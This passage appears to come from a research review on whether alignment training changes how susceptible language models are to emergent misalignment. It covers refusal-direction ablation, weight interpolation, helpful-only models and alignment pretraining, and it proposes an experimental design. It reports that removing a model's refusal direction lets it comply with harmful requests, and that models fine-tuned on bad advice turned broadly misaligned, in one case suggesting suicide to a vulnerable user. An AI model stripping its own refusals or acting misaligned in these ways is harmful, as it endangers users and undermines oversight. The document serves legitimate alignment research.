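| Plain ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the difference of 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Affine edit | 6 | 6 |

Plain ablation moves harmless requests by 6, more than the original gap between them and harmful requests. Later layers may never have received the resulting value in training, so their output could become incoherent. If the harmless average were 0 and the harmful average 4, plain ablation and the affine edit would do the same thing, and only subtraction would disturb harmless requests.

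The second case seems closer to most of the models Arditi and colleagues studied. Subtracting the difference from Llama 3 8B raised the loss on its own harmless replies by 0.246 nats per token, while ablation raised it by 0.018.

The first case seems to apply to a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. Marshall and colleagues report that plain ablation made this model produce nonsense, while the affine edit produced coherent text. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in RWKV than in Llama 2. They tried the affine edit on ten models but show the collapse in only this one, so it may be rare among ordinary chat models.

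Under the affine account, partial ablation would also shift activations on harmless requests. A coefficient α multiplies both groups' average components by approximately 1 − α. In the example, α = 0.5 would reduce the average from 10 to 5 for harmful requests and from 6 to 3 for harmless ones, narrowing the gap from 4 to 2. A series of models with rising α could therefore differ in how they handle ordinary requests as well as in how often they refuse. Measuring the average component on harmless requests before any edit would show how serious this is for a given model.

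### Whether the model still recognises harm

An ablated model that has kept its capability may still not be "less aligned" in the sense that matters for emergent misalignment. According to Young's 2025 comparison, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that jailbreaks suppress refusal without changing the model's internal representation of a request as harmful. If ablation works the same way, the edited model still represents harmful requests as harmful but no longer refuses them.

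The effect of ablation on capability depends on what the deleted direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that its meaning is unclear and that it could represent "harm" or "danger". Their method can't easily separate harm from refusal, because the harmful requests were also the ones that the models refused. Suppose one axis of the activations recorded harm and another recorded refusal, with averages of (1, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The difference between these averages, which gives the direction to delete, would point equally along both axes, so ablation would move (1, 1) to (0, 0) and erase both signals.

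Two of their side experiments give conflicting evidence about whether the direction represents harm. In four pairs of models, harmful prompts activated the direction about as strongly in the base model as in the chat model. They infer that the direction exists before safety training, which later connects it to refusal. That would fit a representation of harm, although the inference is weaker if base models already refuse some harmful requests, as they did in the LessWrong tests. In the other experiment, appending a particular string of characters to harmful requests stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing and lowered activity along the direction to about the level of harmless requests. Earlier work they cite found that such strings barely change the representation of harm, which suggests that the direction represents something else.

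An experimenter could test whether ablation impairs a model's recognition of harm by asking the original and ablated models to label requests as harmful or harmless without answering them. If the ablated model labels them as accurately as the original, ablation has left that recognition largely intact.

Some dispositions survive ablation. Only 1% of ablated Llama 3 8B's replies contained a refusal phrase, but a safety classifier rated 15% of all its replies as safe. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, ablated Llama 3 70B offered to help and then explained that there is none. Ablated Llama 2 7B still responded to safety instructions. Across 12 system prompts, most of them instructions to behave safely or ethically, its harmful-compliance rate averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Ablated Qwen 7B averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The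 literature review in Young's 2026 study mentions a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script the question was written in and that ablation did not remove.

Refusing harmful requests is only one part of alignment, and a model can lose it while keeping the others. Ablation lets researchers test whether a tendency to refuse affects susceptibility. It can't show how a model that never learned to care about harm would behave, and a model trained without refusals might behave differently from an ablated one.

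### Decisions with nothing to refuse

In preliminary tests by Arditi and colleagues, ablation did not seem to change a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal. Fafuła (2026) examined this in much more detail in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* and found several changes.

The task was to predict whether a stock would rise or fall. Two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, were each tested in an original and an ablated version. All four versions received identical briefings on 60 Warsaw-listed companies for each of 18 weeks. Each version made five predictions per company per week, for a total of 21,600. Each prediction included a time horizon, a confidence between 0 and 1 and one sentence of self-criticism. The original models never refused, so the ablation had no refusals to remove.

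| Change after ablation | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the stock will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The rise in optimism was the only preregistered prediction that the data confirmed. It appeared in both models and among both large and medium-sized companies. None of the four versions had any real skill at the task, so the extra optimism didn't reflect better forecasting. Loss of capability is also unlikely to explain it, because every reply from all four versions was in the required format and the two Qwen versions followed the detailed instructions equally well.

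Ablation changed stated confidence in opposite directions in the two models, and by very different amounts. Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly, though it also used fewer words of doubt. This pattern doesn't fit a general loss of inhibition, which would have raised confidence in both models. In all four versions, the five predictions for a given company and week agreed with each other 91% to 95% of the time, so neither stated confidence nor words of doubt are a good guide to how firmly a model holds to its decision.

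Fafuła also found that differences other than the edit can distort comparisons of edited models. The ablated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so an entire run mixed the template's effects with the edit's and had to be repeated. An earlier pilot had compared versions compressed in different ways, and a comparison without that difference overturned its main finding.

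The results show that these two ablated models differ from their originals in more than refusal, but not why. All the predictions concern one task, over a period in which the market rose by 15%. If any small edit pushed optimism up or down at random, both models would become more optimistic a quarter of the time. Fafuła compared each ablated model only with its original, so we can't separate the effect of removing the refusal direction from the effect of changing the weights at all. Ablating a random direction of similar strength would provide a control, much as the random vector did in Ilharco and colleagues' experiment on toxic text.

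## Misalignment training on models that differ in alignment but little in capability

No known study fine-tunes a series of interpolated, vector-edited or refusal-ablated models on the same bad examples and compares how misaligned they become. The closest evidence comes from single edited models and from models whose developers varied alignment through training.

### Edited models

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to become misaligned while keeping an edit in place. To find what the edit should remove, Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since only the description changed, any difference in the response's activations should come from it. The main directions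 of that difference overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects (0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, against less than 0.001 for random directions).

Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The edit may have kept the model from learning that behaviour at all, not just from generalising it to other subjects, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn the behaviour and stay broadly aligned.

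Editing the weights after the misalignment training worked less well. Three such edits left the misalignment in place, and in one case about 97% of the deleted signal returned in the directions it had been removed from.

Refusal ablation may raise misalignment before any misalignment training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study of models meant to comply with every request, found that an ablated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was somewhat misaligned on several tests. But a commenter who had spent a week on similar experiments reported that ablation mostly preserved a model's original dispositions. The effect probably depends on the model and how it is ablated, so an ablated model and its original may start misalignment training with different rates of misalignment.

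### GPT-4o with and without safety training

The helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues built from filtered post-training data is the closest equivalent to a chat model with its safety vector subtracted. Before any misalignment training, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time on 44 questions, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Answers counted as misaligned if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if they only expressed a wish for more power.

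Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this model and the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o on the same datasets. One contained insecure code, and the others contained advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each of these subjects, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong.

All the wrong-advice datasets made the safety-trained model broadly misaligned to a similar degree, while the correct-advice datasets did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and insecure code had a smaller one. The helpful-only model became about as misaligned as the safety-trained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training makes no meaningful difference to emergent misalignment from supervised fine-tuning.

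The two models differed mainly in refusal. Their capabilities should be close because they shared much of their training, but Wang and colleagues give no benchmark scores alongside the comparison. The helpful-only model was also trained to answer every query, which can itself cause misalignment. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, training Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests produced some misalignment, which generally grew with more training. Training on the same amount of harmless data produced no egregious misalignment. The 7% may have a similar cause.

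Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini and a helpful-only version of it for insecure code and for inaccurate answers about health, law and car maintenance. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than o3-mini. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers than when it imitates answers from elsewhere.

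A simple model shows why it might. Let p be the probability of a bad answer and z its log-odds. Supervised training on bad answers raises log p, whose slope with respect to z is 1 − p. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one raises the average reward, which is p, whose slope with respect to z is p(1 − p).

| Starting p | Supervised slope | Reinforcement slope |
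|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The version that already gives bad answers 10% of the time initially learns about nine times as fast under reinforcement learning, but slightly more slowly under supervised training. So a less aligned version could look more susceptible simply because it produces the rewarded behaviour more often.

Speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because nearly all the runs eventually reached the maximum reward. But Wang and colleagues compared the latest checkpoints whose answers were still mostly coherent, so the two versions may have had different amounts of training. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused requests in some areas, so the contrast is less clean than with GPT-4o.

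### Alignment pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied alignment much earlier in training. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens with different text about AI. The unfiltered model received ordinary web text, and the filtered model received the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

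Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from a textbook, and the synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training, and the average score on seven capability tests after all four models had gone through the same post-training.

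| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 49 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 48 |
| Documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 | 46 |
| Documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 | 45 |

Post-training changed the models' ranking, and the model trained with misaligned-AI documents now made the misaligned choice less often than the unfiltered model. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model made that choice on 34% of article questions and the model trained with aligned-AI documents on 9%. Misalignment training therefore started from different rates than the base-model rates in the table.

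Tice and colleagues used three datasets for the misalignment training: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Each dataset made all four models misaligned. Misalignment rates on open-ended questions varied, but no model did consistently better than the others. Tice and colleagues count this as a negative result for alignment pretraining as a protection against such training.

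The four models may still have differed in susceptibility. If the versions that started at 34% and 9% had both ended at a hypothetical 60%, misalignment would have risen by 26 and 51 points respectively, so the more aligned model would have been more susceptible. The starting rates come from two-choice questions, so subtracting them from rates on open-ended questions wouldn't measure the increase. When Tice and colleagues repeated the two-choice test after the misalignment training, the rates had risen substantially in every model.

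The study varied dispositions, or at least the actions a model selects for an AI assistant, while the refusal training was the same for all four models. Capability was only roughly matched. The model trained with aligned-AI documents scored 4 points below the unfiltered one on average, but 11 points below it on both school science and physical common sense. The filtered and unfiltered models were more closely matched, scoring within 2 points of each other on six of the seven tests and 5 points apart on the other. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one pretraining run per model, so they can't tell how much of any gap is due to chance.

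OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) applied the same idea to a model about the size of o4-mini and matched capability more closely. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason by training on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, without any safety training. Afterwards they did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond or competitive programming problems.

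Most of the difference in alignment had also disappeared. The copies still ranked in the expected order on the two-choice questions, but the aligned-AI and misaligned-AI copies scored about the same on most chat tests, and all three copies scored about the same on tests of agents. OpenAI did not give the copies misalignment training. The result would have been hard to interpret because the copies differed so little in alignment.

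### The elasticity hypothesis

Misalignment training might reduce alignment more in a model that starts out more aligned. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return an aligned model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

They treat a language model as a compression program. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by fitting the largest dataset best.

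Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a small new dataset for fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues prove that, as D₃ grows,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The fit to the alignment data therefore worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. With two trillion tokens of pretraining and two billion of alignment training, k would be 1,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the smaller dataset is the softer spring and stretches further under the same force.

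The theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, but real training uses them one after another, which gives the latest data far more influence than its size suggests. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular power-law distribution, which Ji and colleagues call its main limitation.

Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier checkpoint than forward toward a later one. They saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected each one's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it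 may have been lower only because earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

The second experiment is closer to a test of susceptibility. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline slowed after the initial fall. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. This would fit the correlation between model size and emergent misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein reported.

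The hypothesis has a weak and a strong form when applied to a graded series. Suppose a base model gives misaligned answers 40% of the time, and three aligned versions of it do so 5%, 15% and 30% of the time. In the weak form, misalignment training returns all three to about 40%, so misalignment rises by 35, 25 and 10 points. The most aligned version is the most susceptible only because it started furthest below 40%. In the strong form, which the second experiment supports, the order reverses and the version that started at 5% ends up the most misaligned.

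The theorem seems to conflict with the second experiment, in which models with more safe training fell faster. By the formula, a larger alignment dataset should make a model change less under the same fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues explain the faster fall by saying that a model with more safe training starts further from its pretrained behaviour, so the pull back is stronger. An interpolated series could separate the effect of distance from that of dataset size, because its models lie at different distances from the base model but share the same alignment data.

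Later evidence that misalignment training restores pretrained behaviour is mixed at best. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned Qwen models with their pretrained versions, question by question. On 320 questions about harm, the typical score differed significantly from the pretrained model's in all seven misaligned models. On a larger set of everyday questions, it differed in three of five models. The correlation between pretrained and misaligned models' scores was about 0.3, so a question's score in the pretrained model accounts for only about 9% of the variation in its score after misalignment training. If the training restored pretrained behaviour, different bad datasets should also have produced nearly the same scores, but they did not.

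Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity under harmless training by giving their post-trained models another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment stayed at about the same level as after post-training. This result is most informative about the unfiltered model, because the model trained with aligned-AI documents had a misalignment rate of only 9% after pretraining and so had little misalignment to return to.

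Base models provide another test because they have no alignment training to lose. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, training on compliance with harmful requests often left base models more misaligned than models that had already learned to be helpful, honest and harmless. This counts against the strong form, which predicts that the aligned models would end up more misaligned. But the base and aligned models also differed in instruction following and probably in other capabilities, so this comparison has the same confound as the released pairs.

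In *AsFT*, harmful fine-tuning did not move Llama 2's weights back towards the base model, but a different change to the weights could still bring back the base model's behaviour.

### Capability loss that looks like misalignment

Misalignment training can itself make a model less capable, and mistakes can look like misalignment, so matching capability beforehand is not enough. Domingues and colleagues designed EMERGE, the benchmark behind their susceptibility scores, partly to detect this problem. It contains 3,202 test items on eight behaviours. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, judges compare each answer with a reference answer or a known fact, so a model that has forgotten the fact scores badly even if its dispositions haven't changed. For dangerous content, abuse, hostility to humans and help with weapons of mass destruction, a refusal or a safe reply counts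 as aligned.

EMERGE flags a result as possibly confounded if misalignment rises while the average score on the three capability tests falls by more than 5 points. Two of the eight models lost that much. The table compares them with two models that lost nothing. The susceptibility columns average the scores for the four behaviours in each group, and the last column shows the change in the share of coherent replies.

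| Model | Capability, points | Susceptibility, reference answers | Susceptibility, refusal or safe reply | Coherent replies, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 0.63 | 0.48 | −23.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | 0.27 | 0.14 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | 0.28 | 0.13 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −26.5 |

Ministral had the highest susceptibility of all eight models, but Domingues and colleagues warn that part of it may be due to lost capability. Results from the two Gemma models suggest that this part is small. The 4B model lost almost 6 points in capability and the 12B model lost none, yet their susceptibility is nearly the same in both groups of behaviours. Ministral also scored far above the others on behaviours where a plain refusal would have counted as aligned, which forgotten facts can't easily explain. Still, two small Gemma models are weak evidence of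 how Ministral would respond to the same loss.

Incoherence is a separate problem that the capability tests did not detect. Qwen3-8B's capability score rose by one point while its share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 points. EMERGE leaves incoherent replies out of the misalignment rate, so the rate can rise without any new misaligned replies. For example, a model that gives 20 misaligned and 80 aligned replies has a rate of 20%. If 20 of the aligned replies become incoherent, the rate rises to 25% (20 out of 80).

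EMERGE ranks released models, so it can't isolate the effect of alignment, but its scoring formula would matter for a graded series because it adjusts for where each model starts:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

Here r is the rate of a misaligned behaviour, and Δ is the rise in r as a share of the largest rise possible. Suppose three versions start at 0%, 7% and 30% and all end at 60%. Their rates rise by 60, 53 and 30 points, so the first version looks twice as susceptible as the last. Their Δ values are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.43, so by this measure the first looks only 1.4 times as susceptible as the last.

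## What the cases share and how to build a susceptibility experiment from them

The existing experiments, compared in the table below, suggest which edited models would be most useful for studying susceptibility.

| Ends of the path | Measured along the way | Smooth change? | Capability constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before and after preference training (Liu and colleagues) | Conversation score | Yes | MMLU yes, mathematics no (ends only) |
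| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B without and with a preference-trained layer (Zhu and colleagues) | Conversation, knowledge, mathematics | Yes | Llama mostly, Qwen not in mathematics |
| Llama 2 7B base and chat (Peng and colleagues) | Refusal | Flat near the chat model | Not measured |
| Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 base and instruct (Hu and colleagues) | Five capability tests, two weak safety tests | Mostly, with a possible jump at the end | No, especially in mathematics |
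| Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking (Wu and colleagues) | Reasoning style, accuracy | No, abrupt between λ = 0.4 and 0.6 | No, by design |
| Three-million-weight model before and after safety training (Jain and colleagues) | Jailbreak success, safe tasks | Yes | Yes, on simple tasks |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat without and with a safety vector (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Harmful answers, task scores | Too few points | Mostly |
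| 13 chat models before and after refusal ablation (Arditi and colleagues) | Ends only | Unknown | Mostly, with some losses in mathematics |

### Patterns across the cases

Behaviour changed most smoothly where the two endpoints differed by one short stage of training, as in Zephyr and the three-million-weight model. Extrapolation also helped on such short paths, at least for small steps. Liu and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2 to turn lists of arguments into prose without inventing anything. In the example they print, the reply contained invented material at λ = 0.011 and less at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and began to lose coherence. Extrapolation along the path from base to instruct weights made models worse almost immediately.

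However, a short distance between two models' weights doesn't guarantee a smooth path between them. Wu and colleagues measured a distance of 0.027 between the Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking models, and 0.056 between the base and Instruct models. Yet the reasoning marker appeared abruptly on the shorter path, from Instruct to Thinking. The kind of change may matter as well. Preference training mostly makes a model do more or less of something it already does, whereas the Thinking model writes a marker that the Instruct model never writes.

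Few studies measured safety and capability on the same path. Jain and colleagues measured both in their small model, and Chen and colleagues tracked refusal and MMLU as they moved Qwen2.5-7B in the directions of insecure-code and secure-code training. Hu and colleagues also measured both, but one of their safety tests resembled a capability test and the other may mostly reflect answer format. None of these studies ran a good refusal test and several capability tests on a full-size chat model at every λ, so an experimenter would first have to collect those measurements.

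### One model, five versions

Suppose an experimenter has an instruction-following model with 8 billion weights and a copy that has had separate safety training. All results and margins in this example are invented unless attributed to a named source. Averaging the two sets of weights gives versions at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This takes little computation. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), a later version of the ExPO paper by Zheng and colleagues, notes that one 24 GB graphics card is enough to search for a good coefficient for a 7B model.

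The narrow dataset has to be strong enough to affect a model of this size. In tests by Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code caused significant misalignment in 28% of model and seed combinations, and did so consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Reckless medical advice caused it in all 12 models they tried, so the example uses bad medical advice. The experimenter leaves medical questions out of the misalignment test, because bad medical answers would only show that the model had learned its training task. Domingues and colleagues apply the same rule to each of their training subjects, and drop any behaviour with fewer than 100 questions left.

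As a control, a second set of copies trains on the same medical questions with good answers. Domingues and colleagues made such controls for 12 of their 13 datasets and found almost no susceptibility in them. With three random seeds, the design needs 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 training runs.

Let m be the share of answers that are misaligned. Susceptibility is then

S(λ) = m_after(λ) − m_before(λ)

where m_after is the rate after training on bad advice. The table gives invented averages over the three seeds, in percent.

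| λ | Before | After good advice | After bad advice | Susceptibility, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 9 | 32 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 34 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5 | 36 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 38 | 36 |

Susceptibility rises by 16 points from λ = 0 to λ = 1, a slope of 16. Half of that comes from an 8-point rise in the final rate and half from an 8-point fall in the starting rate. If all five versions had ended at 34%, as in the weak form of the elasticity hypothesis, the slope would still have been 8. The experimenter should report the changes in both rates, since only a rising final rate would support the strong form.

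The same arithmetic complicates comparisons between released models. If every model ended at the same alignment score, the starting score and the change in score would have a correlation of −1, whatever caused the change. This may account for part of the −0.60 correlation that Schreiber and Goldstein found between starting alignment and its decline. Measurement error also makes the correlation more negative, because a model that scores too high by chance before training will appear to lose more. Plotting susceptibility against λ avoids this measurement problem, since the experimenter sets λ rather than measuring it.

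The copies trained on good advice show how much of the slope is specific to bad advice. Here their misalignment rises by one point at every λ, so ordinary fine-tuning contributes nothing to the slope. If the rise had been one point at λ = 0 and nine points at λ = 1, half of the 16-point slope would have come from alignment weakening under any fine-tuning.

Three seeds are few, given how much results can vary. On a ten-point scale, Schreiber and Goldstein measured gaps between the insecure-code and secure-code copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 of 3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with another. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the gaps were +0.33 and −0.37. If susceptibility has a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, the 15 bad-advice runs give the slope a standard error of

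4 / √(3 × 0.625) = 2.9 points

where 0.625 is the sum of the squared distances of the five λ values from their mean. The 95% confidence interval is then about ±6.3 points. A slope of 16 would stand out clearly, but a slope of 5 would be indistinguishable from zero.

The experimenter should also repeat the analysis for each behaviour separately. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions most commonly used to measure emergent misalignment. In 68% of those pairs, the two models' susceptibility scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

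### Floor and ceiling effects

A rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a given change in percentage points may mean different things at different starting rates. Suppose one version goes from 10% to 30% misaligned answers and a more aligned one goes from 2% to 20%. The first version is more susceptible if the change is measured in percentage points (20 against 18), but the second is more susceptible if it is measured in the odds of a misaligned answer, which grow 12-fold for the second and 3.9-fold for the first.

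The EMERGE formula, which divides the rise by the largest rise possible, corrects for the ceiling but hardly changes results near the floor. Here it gives 0.22 and 0.18, the same order as the raw points. The ceiling matters most for behaviours that are common from the start, such as deception, which had starting rates of 46% to 70% in the models Domingues and colleagues tested.

In the main example, the three measures agree. From λ = 0 to λ = 1, the rise grows from 20 to 36 points, the EMERGE score from 0.22 to 0.37, and the odds ratio from 3.9 to 30. If the measures disagreed, the experimenter could conclude only that the answer depends on the scale.

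Estimates of odds are imprecise near the floor. With 1,000 independent answers, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate between about 1.3% and 3.1%, so the 30-fold increase could be anything from 19-fold to 47-fold. Several answers to the same question aren't independent, which makes the range wider. A pilot run helps to avoid both limits, because the experimenter can adjust the amount of training until the final rates are between 20% and 60%.

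### Is capability equal?

The experiment first assumes that all five versions are equally capable. An equivalence test can check this because it requires evidence that any difference is small. An ordinary significance test can't confirm it, because it may miss a real difference when there are too few questions. The experimenter chooses a margin in advance, say 2 points, and accepts two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −2 and +2. If the true difference is as large as the margin, the chance of wrongly accepting the versions as equivalent is at most 5%.

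Suppose two versions differ by 0.7 points on a benchmark, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions. The standard error of the difference is then about √(0.10/n) for n questions.

| Questions | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.9 to 3.3 | No | No |
| 12,000 | 0.2 to 1.2 | Yes | Yes |

The difference on the small benchmark isn't significant, but a 3-point difference can't be ruled out, while the difference on the large benchmark is real but too small to matter. Every pair of versions has to pass the test, including those in the middle, because the Gemma and Qwen paths show that capability can peak between two equal ends. The experimenter should also test knowledge, mathematics and instruction following separately, since one can stay constant along a path while another changes sharply.

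The right margin depends on how strongly capability affects susceptibility. Suppose the versions fail the test because capability rises steadily by 4 points from λ = 0 to λ = 1. If each point of capability adds b points of susceptibility, the capability difference accounts for 4b points of the 16-point slope.

| b | Explained by 4 points of capability | Share of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1 points | Under 1% |
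| 1 | 4 points | 25% |
| 4 | 16 points | 100% |

Published results are compatible with any value in this range. Domingues and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B susceptibility scores of 0.217 and 0.220, though the larger model scores 10 points higher on MMLU-Pro in the tests by Hu and colleagues, which gives b = 0.03. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which bad medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B 0% to 9%. If those two models differed by 10 points in capability (an invented figure), b would be between 3.3 and 4.2, enough to explain most or all of the slope. Both estimates compare models of different sizes, which differ in more than capability, so the experimenter would do better to estimate b within the experiment.

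### Does λ change only alignment?

The second assumption, that λ changes nothing else that affects susceptibility, can't be strictly true. Even in Jain and colleagues' small model, which kept its accuracy on safe tasks, safety training made the output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. Such side effects matter only if they could produce the slope.

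A control series helps to test this. It starts from the same model at λ = 0 and moves the weights just as far in a direction unrelated to alignment. For each layer i,

θ_i(λ) = θ_i(0) + λ ‖τ_i‖ d_i / ‖d_i‖

where τ_i is that layer's part of the alignment vector and d_i is the control direction. This adapts the noise formula of Peng and colleagues. They tried eight random directions for Llama 2 7B Chat and found that the average of three was already close to the final average. Here the experimenter can pair a different random direction with each of the three seeds.

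Random directions may be too weak a control. In the projections by Ponkshe and colleagues, random directions usually preserved less of an update's effect than the main base-to-chat directions, even though both kept the same share of its squared length. A random series therefore controls for how far the weights move, but not for the effects of training that moves them equally far.

A direction trained on a harmless task is a stronger control. The experimenter can fine-tune the λ = 0 model on mathematics, scale the resulting weight change to the same length in each layer, and use that as d. If this series raises capability by 4 points and susceptibility by 2, and leaves alignment unchanged, it also suggests that b is 0.5, assuming the extra capability caused the whole rise in susceptibility.

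Another option is to scramble the alignment vector. Singular value decomposition writes each matrix of τ as a sum of terms σ_j u_j v_jᵀ, each of which maps an input direction v_j to an output direction u_j. Shuffling which u_j is paired with which v_j gives a matrix with the same norm and the same directions, but it should no longer have the same effect. This control is only a suggestion, and researchers would have to check that the scrambled models still write coherent text.

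The experimenter needs to measure alignment in the control series too, because even random noise can change it. Peng and colleagues found that, when no system prompt was used, slightly perturbed copies of Vicuna 7B v1.3 refused more often than the original. Some perturbed copies of Llama 2 7B Chat also resisted jailbreak prompts that worked on the original, though there were only four such prompts.

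Suppose the random series has a slope of 1 and the mathematics series a slope of 3. The alignment slope then exceeds the mathematics slope, the larger of the two controls, by 13 points. The standard error of that difference is about 4.1 points, so the difference is still clearly above zero. Each control series adds four new versions, or 24 training runs if the experimenter repeats both medical datasets.

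### Does the training act alike?

The third assumption is that the bad medical advice affects every version in the same way. Interpolated versions meet this assumption better than released models do, because they share an architecture and have trainable matrices in the same layers. But one version may learn the advice faster than another, so the experimenter should compare checkpoints with equal loss on unseen examples of bad advice, as well as checkpoints from the same training step.

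Suppose the λ = 1 version reaches a lower final loss than the λ = 0 version. It gives misaligned answers 38% of the time at the end of training, but 30% when its loss equals the λ = 0 version's final loss. Its susceptibility at equal loss is then 28 points instead of 36, and the difference between the two versions falls from 16 points to 8, so faster learning would account for half of the original slope.

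Some evidence supports using loss for this comparison. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules for one narrow dataset and found no strong run that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Matching on loss is still imperfect, because a more aligned version may start with a higher loss on bad advice and need a larger weight change to reach the same level. Comparing versions at equal steps shows what the same training does to each, and comparing them at equal loss shows what happens once each has learned the advice equally well.

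### Which result would favour which cause

If all three checks pass, a steep slope in the alignment series and nearly flat slopes in the control series would favour alignment training as the cause of the difference in susceptibility. An upward slope would mean that alignment training makes the model more susceptible, and a downward slope would mean that it protects the model.

A flat slope at fixed capability would count against alignment training as the cause, but it wouldn't show that capability is the cause, because capability never varied. Testing capability requires a series in which it varies. A path like Gemma's, where capability peaks in the middle, is useful for this even though it fails the equivalence test. The table shows the susceptibility that each explanation predicts on such a path, assuming that b = 2 if capability is the cause.

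| λ | Capability score | Alignment is the cause | Capability is the cause | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
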